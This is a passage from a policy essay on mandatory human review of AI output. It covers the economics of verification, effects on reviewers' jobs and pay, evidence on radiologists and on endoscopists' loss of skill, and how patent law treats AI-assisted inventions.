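In the model, a person tries a problem first and then asks non-autonomous AI for help. Under a review requirement, the AI produces the answer and a person examines it. This is closer to a human solver supervising AI workers, which the model allows only when AI is autonomous. But that solver sees only the problems the AI can't solve. If the AI's knowledge rises from 0.85 to 0.99, the number of agents she can supervise rises from 13 to 200. An accountant who must spend six minutes on every return still reviews ten an hour, however good the AI is.

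The model also leaves out the main reason for review laws, which is that people may act on a wrong AI answer that looks right. In the model, an agent that can't solve a problem always knows this and asks for help. But an accountant who reviews tax returns has to find the wrong ones herself, which usually takes knowledge. A review requirement could therefore raise the pay of experts relative to everyone else.

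The findings depend on how non-autonomous AI is defined. *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024), an account of the research by the economists' own business school, IESE, defines it as AI that always needs human assistance to produce anything. In this account, more knowledgeable people gain more from such AI because they assist it better, which is nearly the opposite of the published result. IESE's definition is closer to a review requirement than the published one.

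One part of the published result may still apply. If a shortage of reviewers leaves computing power idle, the price of AI should fall, and less knowledgeable workers could get cheap advice. But the law would have to let them use the AI as an adviser without a second person checking their work.

### Checking as the scarce input

As machine work gets cheaper, people's capacity to check it becomes the limit on useful output, according to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They express the cost of verifying a task as

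reviewer's wage × time until an error would show / reviewer's experience

Experienced reviewers can foresee a problem instead of waiting for it to appear, but they also cost more. If a reviewer with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

A firm will pay no more for verification than the task is worth to it. If automation is cheap but checking is expensive, the firm has a reason to use the output unchecked, particularly if other people will bear some of the harm. MIT Sloan gives the example of software, where AI writes more code than anyone can realistically audit and companies often ship it anyway.

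Compulsory review also has an economic justification unrelated to jobs, because it can stop firms from passing the risk of unchecked AI outputs to others. A firm that must check the outputs has to pay for the checking, go back to human work or give up the service. It could also fake the review, which is cheaper than all three. Catalini and colleagues favour making firms liable for the harm, which would let firms decide how much checking is worthwhile.

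Catalini and colleagues doubt that human review can last. In their model, people gain experience by combining education with practice, and without any practice their experience only decays. When machines take over routine work, juniors lose the practice that would have made them good reviewers, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior workers face the "Codifier's Curse", in which their corrections become training data for the system that will replace them.

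The first of these predictions rests on the model's assumption that people gain experience only from routine work or simulation, and not from reviewing. This seems too strong. A junior accountant who reviews ten returns an hour sees far more cases than one who prepares a single return, and she might learn from them if somebody tells her which errors she missed. Only evidence on actual reviewers can show whether they gain or lose skill.

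Under the Codifier's Curse, a firm would dismiss its reviewers once the machine had learned from their corrections. A legal duty to have humans review AI decisions would force the firm to keep paying them, even if they had almost nothing left to correct.

Firms may try to get around the shortage by having one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar systems will tend to miss the same errors, but they assume the size of this effect and do not measure it. In Canale's tests of AI as a reviewer, three models reviewed 300 made-up company projects against written rules. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 95% of the individual reviews right, but it got every review right for only 77% of projects. A company that needed every review of a project to be right would still have had to find and fix the errors in the other 23%.

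### Who gets the reviewing work

The accountant who loses an hour of preparation and the person who gains six minutes of review need not be the same. Let v be the reviewer's wage as a multiple of the old worker's. The price becomes rv + c, and hours become

r(rv + c)^(−ε)

With the free machine, the six-minute review and an ε of 1, hours fall to a third of their old level if the reviewer is a partner who earns three times as much. If the reviewer is someone abroad who earns a fifth as much, the price falls to $1.20 and hours rise to five times their old level, but none of those hours go to local accountants. Total pay is the same in both cases.

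Firms will choose the cheapest reviewer the law allows. Demirer and colleagues expect that some will hire a single worker, possibly a less skilled one, to verify a long chain of AI output. A law that sets no qualifications for reviewers encourages this. A firm that only wants a signature will prefer a junior or offshore reviewer with no authority to disagree.

Licensing has the opposite effect. In India, AI can draft a company's accounts, but only a chartered accountant can certify them (*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, 2026). The required signature keeps the work with a qualified profession, and if the profession limits entry, its members may be able to charge more for it. In Gans and Goldfarb's model (*O-Ring Automation*, 2026), partial automation can raise labour income because the remaining tasks are bottlenecks for production and become more valuable. A signature may be a bottleneck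 merely because the law requires it, in which case accountants gain at their clients' expense.

A review requirement does not protect the junior who used to draft the accounts. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated part. Laws that require review by a physician or other licensed professional fit this description, so they may protect the people who were least likely to need it.

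### Moving the work to places without the rule

A firm can avoid some review requirements by moving. If one country requires a human to review every AI-written market report and its neighbour does not, clients can buy cheaper reports from the neighbour. The first country then loses the reviewing jobs along with the rest of the industry. A rule that protects the person a decision is about, as Article 22 does, is harder to avoid because it generally applies based on where that person is. A bank that lends to people in Germany can't avoid the rule by running its model in another country, although it may be able to employ the reviewers there.

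Ide and Talamas (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, study a stronger restriction, a ban on autonomous AI in an emerging economy. In their model, before AI, the emerging economy does routine knowledge work and an advanced economy specialises in solving problems. They find that the ban does little to help the emerging economy's less skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people. This is probably because AI agents in the advanced economy still compete for the same routine work, while local experts cannot use them. Ide and Talamas call for global coordination, which seems unlikely soon, since the EU's own institutions have not yet agreed on Article 22.

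### Review rules compared with taxes and transfers

Unions have reasons besides pay to want reviewers, but a legislature that wants to protect jobs should compare a review requirement with other ways of helping the same workers. Suppose accountants used to prepare 1,000 tax returns a month at $60 each. A machine now prepares each return for $0.60, and mandatory review adds $6. The table compares what reviewers earn under the rule with what clients lose because the price is $6.60 instead of $0.60. The loss includes the loss to clients who would have bought a return at $0.60 but go without at $6.60.

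| ε | Hours of review a month | Reviewers' pay | Loss to clients | Loss per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 302 | $18,100 | $27,800 | $1.54 |
| 1 | 909 | $54,500 | $143,900 | $2.64 |
| 1.5 | 2,741 | $164,500 | $838,200 | $5.10 |

The rule supports the most jobs where demand is most elastic, but that is also where it costs clients the most per dollar reviewers earn. The figures in the bottom row are exaggerated, since demand for tax returns would not keep growing at that rate while the price fell by 99%, but the pattern would hold for less extreme numbers.

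A $6 tax on each automated return would cause the same loss to clients. But it would raise as much money as the reviewers earn under the rule, and the government could pay that money to displaced accountants, who would be free to do other work. On these assumptions, the tax is better than a review that catches nothing.

A review requirement acts like a tax on AI use, and other taxes may do less damage. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on the excess profits from automation, returned to workers as a credit or a payroll tax rebate. It contrasts this with a tax on AI inputs, which can discourage useful adoption. A review requirement can do the same, because it raises the cost of every use, even those that earn no excess profit. Transfers can also reach people whom reviewing jobs would not help, such as the junior who used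 to draft the accounts.

The best economic case for review rules is that the alternatives, such as a surcharge or a tax on automation, are hard to administer. A surcharge requires a way to measure excess profits from automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes a tax on each automated task, because a firm that replaces workers reduces their spending on other firms' products as well as its own. With ten equal firms, each loses only a tenth of the demand that its own automation destroys, and the tax would charge it for the other nine tenths. But the government would have to observe how much each firm automates and send the money to the right people every year. Under a review requirement, firms pay workers directly, so there is no budget item for a later government to cut. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because checking that reviews are real is also difficult.

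Existing taxes may also favour machines. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research finding that tax codes subsidise capital relative to labour, so firms adopt technology that saves on payroll without making the economy more productive. A review requirement pushes in the other direction, but only for the decisions it covers and by an amount that depends on how long a review takes, so it would correct the imbalance only by luck. The same work cites Korinek and Lockwood's argument that wages could fall very far if machines become near-perfect substitutes for human thinking, unless people share in income that does not come from work. Review rules would do little about this for people who aren't reviewers.

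The comparison changes if reviewers catch errors. At $6 a case, the reviewer who cut a model's error rate from 10% to 7.7% would cost about $260 for each net error removed. A wrongly refused housing claim does far more harm than that, so the rule would be worth having even without counting the value of the reviewer's job. With the better model, she added errors, so the rule would cause harm on top of the cost of her pay.

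A rule meant to protect jobs should probably expire. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a model in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and new ones choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. The same reasoning would support requiring review long enough to protect mid-career accountants, but not so long that students train for jobs that exist only because of the law.

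## What is known about jobs, pay and skill

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a review mandate on employment. A good test would compare two groups of workers who do the same job with the same AI, with only one group under the mandate. State laws on insurance denials may eventually allow this comparison because they take effect at different times, but Arizona's took effect only in July 2026. Translation could provide another test, because courts often require a certified human translator and most commercial clients do not.

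The closest evidence so far comes from comparing occupations in which the law reserves the final signature for a person with occupations without such a rule. This comparison can show whether a reserved occupation has survived the arrival of AI, but not how many jobs the rule saved, because occupations such as radiology and call centre work also differ in many other ways.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025,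 up 9% in a year. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports a rise of 6.6%, based on a different survey.

American rules give radiologists considerable protection from being replaced by AI. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. In September 2025, Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explained that the Food and Drug Administration also has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. A hospital that pays for a radiologist's signature is therefore also buying insurance cover, so it would have a reason to pay her even if she never corrected the software.

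But these rules probably explain only part of the pattern. Demand for scans has risen as Americans have aged and more have gained health insurance. Radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, faster than the number of radiologists. Britain is about 30% short of radiologists without having Medicare's payment rule, though doctors report on scans there too. The 30% figure comes from *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026), a viewpoint article whose first author works for the scanner maker GE HealthCare.

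Cheaper and faster imaging has raised demand before. Within a year of Vancouver General Hospital replacing film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% with CT scans. In the United States, imaging per insured patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Works in Progress reports no layoffs of radiologists.

Radiologists also do work other than reading scans. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A commenter objected that the total included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, so for a radiologist who mainly reads scans, AI could take over more of the job than this figure suggests.

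Radiology is not yet a proper test of the labour-demand formula, which predicts what happens when review takes much less time than the original work. In most of the field, radiologists still read the whole scan and also check the software's findings. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort the software's true findings from its false ones. The review share may then be close to 1 or higher. Breast screening may change sooner, since AI cut human reading by more than 40% in two European trials.

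How doctors are paid also affects their incentive to use AI. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) points out that a radiologist who earns a fee for each reading loses income when software takes one over, while a salaried doctor in a Danish public hospital does not. Payments can also encourage doctors to use software that achieves little. Medicare used to pay American radiologists $7 extra for reading a mammogram with early detection software, and by 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms, although large studies found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate.

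Rising demand can account for most of the growth in radiology jobs. The rules requiring human review mainly limit how many jobs hospitals could cut if the software became good enough to work alone. As the software improves, radiology jobs will depend less on its weaknesses and more on these rules.

### Auditors, lawyers and doctors who review denials

The evidence is weaker for other occupations in which only a licensed professional can sign off the work. In India, where only a chartered accountant can certify a company's accounts, software increasingly handles invoices, bank reconciliation and tax return preparation, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*. Vendors report large time savings, but no independent audit has confirmed them. The signature rule is also no guide to how many bookkeepers and juniors a firm still needs.

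Similarly, only a licensed lawyer can appear in court for a client, but software can do the research behind the argument. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of two specialist legal research tools, which found hallucination rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's tool. At those rates, a firm needs someone to check the output even if the law doesn't require it. Newer tools may make fewer errors, and error rates don't show how many lawyers firms employ.

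The Cigna case suggests that the number of doctors employed to review insurance denials under the same statute could depend heavily on what regulators accept as review. A full-time doctor works roughly 320 hours in two months. At 1.2 seconds per claim, Cigna's 300,000 refusals in that time took up about a third of one doctor's working hours. At five minutes per claim, they would have occupied nearly 80 doctors.

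### Exposed occupations without a signature rule

Customer support has no comparable protection. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* puts the cost of a human call centre agent at about 8 to 20 rupees a minute, compared with 4 to 9 for a managed AI voice service. India's top IT firms, which do much besides customer support, together added only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year.

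Even here, some companies have kept people or brought them back without being legally required to. The Indian report describes a "Klarna-style" reversal, named after the Swedish payments company, in which a business automates customer service too aggressively and then brings back human staff because quality suffers. It also cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that resolving a query with generative AI will cost over $3 by 2030, more than many offshore agents cost. A review mandate would add no jobs where companies would have kept the staff anyway.

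Young workers seem to have fared worst in occupations exposed to AI. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, cites payroll research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations after late 2022. For young software developers, the decline was about 20%. The declines were in employment rather than pay, and were concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than assist with it. In a separate study of 65 million American workers, junior employment at firms recruiting people to integrate generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms. These firms hired fewer juniors but did not dismiss more of them, and senior employment showed no break in trend.

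AI may not have caused all of this. Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, and when researchers accounted for remote work in hiring data, AI's apparent effect shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

In his own research, Gan scored all 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, an American database of occupations, by how far each consists of producing something rather than judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations with more producing have grown more slowly in every period he examined since 2012, and the gap did not widen after 2022. Most of the gap was between broad families of occupations. Jobs that involve a lot of checking were therefore already growing faster a decade before ChatGPT, so a comparison of radiologists with call centre agents will partly reflect that older trend.

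### The compliance premium

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, suggest that pay will increasingly go to people who carry legal risk, and less to those who do the most difficult thinking. They call this the "compliance premium". If they are right, radiologists could be paid more for signing a report and taking legal responsibility for it, even as the cost of reading the scan falls.

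Their hypothesis comes from an index of how easily AI could take over 923 American occupations. They broke these down into 2,087 activities and had four language models score each activity for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. A fixed table converts the two scores into a number between 0 and 1:

- An activity that AI can fully perform at little risk scores 1.
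- If a failure could lead to legal action (a risk of 4), the score can't exceed 0.3, however capable the AI is.
- If a failure could endanger someone's life (a risk of 5), the score is 0.

Each task gets the lowest score of any activity in it, and each occupation gets the average score of its tasks, weighted by importance. Data scientists (0.71) and editors (0.70) are the most exposed, while oral surgeons score 0.

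The index can't confirm the hypothesis because it contains no data on wages, and Gao and Huang present it as a snapshot of 2026 that needs further modelling. Its caps also produce much of the result, because limiting the scores of risky occupations makes them look protected. Gao and Huang tried looser and stricter caps and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed, but this doesn't show that pay follows the ranking. Dishwashers also score 0, presumably because their work is physical, so a low score is a poor measure of legal responsibility.

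Gao and Huang also asked 31 experts to rate a sample of 100 activities. On the activities that divided the models most, legal and management experts rated the risk at 2.86 on average, compared with 2.51 for the models. This suggests that managers worry about liability more than the models' scores imply, and that worry may slow automation. The ratings are not evidence that managers pay more to the person who bears the liability.

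Radiologists' pay fits the hypothesis that signing for AI's work raises pay, but a shortage of radiologists would raise it too. A better test would follow people in one profession and compare the pay of those who sign for AI's work with the pay of those who do not. As with licensing, any pay premium probably depends most on how few people are allowed to sign.

### The quality of the remaining work

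Agten, one of the three contributors to *Three Futures*, expects a low-paid group of reviewers to emerge by 2035. He imagines radiology splitting into a small elite, a group that performs hands-on procedures, and a large remote workforce that audits AI output at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay. Beger instead expects fewer radiologists, with better but harder jobs. Software would read the routine scans, while radiologists would read the ambiguous, rare and high-stakes ones and be responsible for AI reports issued under their names.

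These are opinions, and by the article's own account Agten's scenario has the least direct evidence. Some readers objected that the EU's AI Act rules out his audit workforce because the Act requires radiologists to sign off. This seems backwards, since his auditors have jobs because someone has to sign. A law that required only a signature would help to create such a workforce, though one that required a doctor to read every scan in full would prevent it.

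The pace of the work is already a problem. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Reading 200 studies in a ten-hour shift allows three minutes for each. Software can add interruptions. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a survey of endoscopists at American veterans' hospitals in which half said their AI devices produced too many false positives. Most still supported using them.

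Peer review at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, shows that counting reviews can fail to reveal when they become less thorough. Gan finds that each paper has continued to receive about four reviews since 2021, even as submissions grew. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers have become less confident in their judgements.

Reviewers may also have to answer for work they could not realistically check. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing law has no way to specify what a professional's signature means when someone or something else did the work. It proposes, among other things, a credential that would make its holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs. An injured patient would then know whom to sue. But unless the holder also had the time to check the output and the power to refuse it, she would be a moral crumple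 zone, employed to take the blame for errors she had little chance to prevent.

### Where future reviewers would learn

Catalini and colleagues argue that professions will run short of reviewers once AI takes over juniors' work. Current employment data can't settle whether they are right, and Gan's version of the argument shows why.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior reviewers, 3.3% of whom leave each year, and it takes ten years to become senior. If firms halve their entry-level hiring, the number of senior reviewers stays at 1,000 for ten years and then falls slowly towards 500. Thirty years after the cut, there are still about 760. A legislature that waited for a visible shortage would therefore act decades too late. Gan stresses that nobody has tested this prediction. His own comparison of younger and older workers found no effect, though he could not observe hiring.

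Beger and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could damage skill. Trainees may never acquire it, experienced doctors may lose it, or people may learn to repeat the AI's mistakes. Nobody knows how common any of these will be in specialist training.

### Whether doctors lose skill after using AI

The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

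In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%).

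The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients in the two periods differed. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. But the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which makes the result more convincing, because men are more likely to have adenomas and the detection rate should therefore have risen slightly. However, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

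A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table compares unaided detection in the two studies. An odds ratio below 1 means doctors became less likely to find a growth, after allowing for differences between doctors.

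| Doctors | Before AI | After exposure to AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas. The apparent improvement among inexperienced Norwegian doctors is also misleading, because several of those with low detection rates performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The odds ratio shows almost no change. The inexperienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by then, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill.

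Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help an agency that relies on human reviewers, because they would be working with AI every day.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that used AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies, and there were 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Like the Polish doctors, they worked both with and without AI, but their unaided detection rate did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the others stayed about the same.

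A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern about the Japanese data. Doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without AI, and the cancer rate was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, so more of those examined without AI may have had cancer to begin with.

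One of the three studies found a decline in unaided skill. Lasting loss among experienced doctors is possible but far from established. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviews randomised trials and finds that trainees detect more adenomas with AI switched on, but none of the trials tested them afterwards without it. Calafiore quotes a concern from an editorial that AI could be a "crutch" that hides trainees' weaknesses until they work without it.

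### How lost skill would weaken review

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) points out that a reviewer has to understand the task she has delegated in order to recognise when the machine is wrong. If she loses skill, she will catch fewer of its errors, and the review requirement may start to do harm even though the law and the model have not changed.

The reviewer in the benefits example catches 50% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 3% of right ones. With a model that gets 6.5% of claims wrong, she reduces the error rate to about 6.1%. If her detection rate fell by a fifth to 40%, roughly the relative decline in the Polish study, the error rate after her review would be 6.7%, which is higher than the model's own. Nobody has measured whether the loss of skill seen in finding adenomas also occurs in reviewing claims, but the example shows that when a model is already fairly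 accurate, a small loss of skill can be enough for review to add more errors than it removes.

The most direct remedy is regular practice without AI. An accountancy firm could have its reviewers prepare one return in ten from scratch and review the other nine. If preparation takes an hour and review takes six minutes, the average human time per return would rise from 6 minutes to 11.4. This would nearly double the labour cost, so firms that compete on price are unlikely to do it unless a law or a professional body requires it. Juniors could also learn by preparing some of these returns. If the firm ran the model on the same returns and hid its answers until the accountant had finished, it could compare the two sets of answers and find out how often each was wrong.

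Hospitals already monitor doctors' skill in a similar way. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tracks each doctor's detection rate and how long they spend looking, and helps those with low rates. Individual records matter because averages can hide opposite changes. Among the six experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, three detected more after exposure to AI and three detected less.

Training programmes could also delay the use of AI until trainees reach a set standard without it. It is not known how long they should wait, because trainees working without AI may miss growths in the patients they examine. Trials could help to answer this by testing trainees again with the software switched off.

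## Why a patent needs a human inventor

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of the application. In return, the applicant must publish a description that would let a skilled reader make the invention. The patent ends with numbered claims, each listing the features something must have for the patent to cover it.

Companies own most patents, but a company can't be an inventor. The right to a patent starts with the person who made the invention, and an employer gets it from her by contract or by law. If no person made the invention, there is no right for an employer to acquire. American law also requires each inventor to sign a statement that she believes she is an original inventor of an invention claimed in the application.

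### What counts as conception

American courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) applies a test from court rulings, set out in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The inventor must have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand" and known every feature in the claim clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experiments.

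Suppose a chemist decides in January to develop a glue that sets in cold seawater. In March she works out which polymer would work and how to make it. In May a technician makes a batch from her notes, and in June a colleague tests it and finds that it holds. The chemist conceived the glue in March, since in January she had only a goal. The technician and the colleague helped with what patent lawyers call reduction to practice, which does not by itself make anyone an inventor.

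USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), which the office has since withdrawn, cites several cases on the limits of conception. VerHoef recognised that he needed to connect the cord of a dog harness to the dog's toes, but someone else proposed how to do it, so VerHoef was not the sole inventor. In another case, a scientist hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce antigen particles of a certain size. The court held that he had not conceived the particles, because he had no definite understanding of whether or how the yeast would produce them. A person who makes an invention accidentally without noticing has not conceived it either.

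In fields where results are hard to predict, an inventor's idea may become definite only when an experiment succeeds. Courts then treat conception and reduction to practice as simultaneous. This doctrine is the best argument for treating someone who tests a model's output as an inventor.

### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied for patents in several countries on two inventions and named his system DABUS as the sole inventor. Singh, Sareen and Joshi, in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, describe the inventions as a design for food storage and a flashing light for emergencies. Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to their conception. If he had named himself as the inventor, the patent offices would probably have processed the applications like any others. Because he refused, the courts had to decide whether a machine could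 be an inventor.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and requires a statement of what the inventor believes, which Thaler had signed on DABUS's behalf.

Thaler argued that excluding AI would make patents depend on how an invention was made, contrary to another part of the Act. The court replied that this provision could not override the definition of an inventor. Thaler also argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation, which the court called speculative. The court stressed that it was not deciding whether people could patent inventions they had made with the help of AI. In April 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

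In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023), all five justices held that an inventor must be a natural person. According to *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), the British statute defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". Thaler argued that he was still entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court rejected this because an invention is not tangible property that can pass to the owner of the machine. Anyone else who wants the patent has to claim it through the inventor, and Thaler could not do so because there was no inventor.

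Baker McKenzie's *Do AIs Dream of Being an Inventor* lists twelve jurisdictions that have rejected applications naming an AI as the inventor, including Australia, Canada and South Korea. The European Patent Office has also refused them. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor but accepted an application that named Thaler and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. Thaler's German patent attorney, Malte Köllner, argued in World IP Review that the decision offered a way to harmonise European practice. This approach would let applicants be open about the machine's role, but it also names as inventor someone who said he had not invented anything.

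Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler on 30 January 2025. According to Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu's *AI Update*, the court found that the Patent Act provides rights and procedures only for inventions made by natural persons. Japan's Software Information Center reports that the Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026 and that the legislature is now expected to decide whether AI-generated inventions deserve protection.

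South Africa did grant Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office checked little more than the paperwork. The grant would be of limited use in the United States. The USPTO normally lets an applicant keep the filing date of an earlier foreign application, but not if that application names an AI tool as the sole inventor.

All these courts were interpreting statutes written with people in mind, and none had to decide what AI can do. In 2024 the USPTO acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would count as inventing if a human did them. Copyright law has a similar rule, which the US Supreme Court left in place in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

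### How the American guidance changed

The Federal Circuit had left open what happens when a person invents something with AI. The USPTO first answered this in guidance of 13 February 2024, using the Pannu factors, a test from a 1998 case about which members of a team are joint inventors. Each joint inventor must:

- contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention
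- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

The office reasoned that someone who worked alone with an AI system should also have to pass this test for every claim in the patent.

On 28 November 2025, the USPTO withdrew the whole document. Its new guidance applies the Pannu factors, a test for joint inventors, only to teams with more than one human. The office argues that an AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no possible joint inventor. It compares AI to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. AI may "provide services and generate ideas", but it remains a tool, so the office asks only whether the person conceived the invention.

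Lawyers disagree about how much the November 2025 guidance changed. Rich and Borella (2025) call the change a "point of emphasis". They say the old and new guidance rest on the same court rulings, but a new administration wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the new guidance a significant policy shift. In its announcement, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), the USPTO says the same standard applies to every invention, with or without AI.

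Rich and Borella are right about the law, since the office cannot change what the courts have held. But the two tests can give different answers. Suppose a claim has five features, and the chemist thought of three while the other two came from a model. Under the 2024 guidance, her three features would probably be a significant contribution, so she could be the inventor. She would fail the 2025 test if it requires her to have conceived the whole claim herself, but she would pass easily if it lets her treat the model's output like facts from a reference book.

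The office seems to intend the more generous reading, because it quotes old rulings that allow inventors to use other people's ideas and help. Cases where the model supplies all five features are difficult, because the guidance describes AI as a tool "used by the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes that such a person exists.

Examiners are unlikely to resolve this, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. The 2024 guidance instructed examiners to carefully evaluate any evidence to the contrary in the file. The 2025 guidance omits that instruction and calls for rejection in only one specific case, when an application names an AI system or another non-human as an inventor.

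Disputes are therefore more likely to arise later, when a patent owner sues a competitor and the competitor argues that no human invented the product. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that the guidance does not bind the courts. As of November 2026, judges had not ruled on its approach. Based on the ruling in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the firm also fears that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people did conceive.

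### From designing the solution to checking it

The chemist could use AI in several ways to develop her glue. The 2025 guidance gives no worked examples involving AI, so the table's last column is an inference from the definition of conception.

| What the chemist does | Is she the inventor under the 2024 guidance? | Is she the inventor under the 2025 guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the polymer and has a model find the best proportions | Yes | Yes, for the general design |
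| Sets a narrow problem and picks one of 1,000 polymers that the model proposes | Depends on her prompt and what she adds | Doubtful |
| Builds a model to find such a polymer | Possibly | Probably not, unless she foresaw the solution |
| Only checks a finished recipe | Not normally | No |

If she designs the polymer herself, the model does roughly what the technician did in May. But the answer can vary from claim to claim. She conceived a glue made from these two ingredients, but if the model then finds that the glue is ten times stronger with exactly 37% of one ingredient, she did not have that proportion in mind. If a separate claim covers only that proportion, her best argument is that anyone with ordinary skill could have found it by routine testing. The more surprising the figure is, the weaker that argument becomes.

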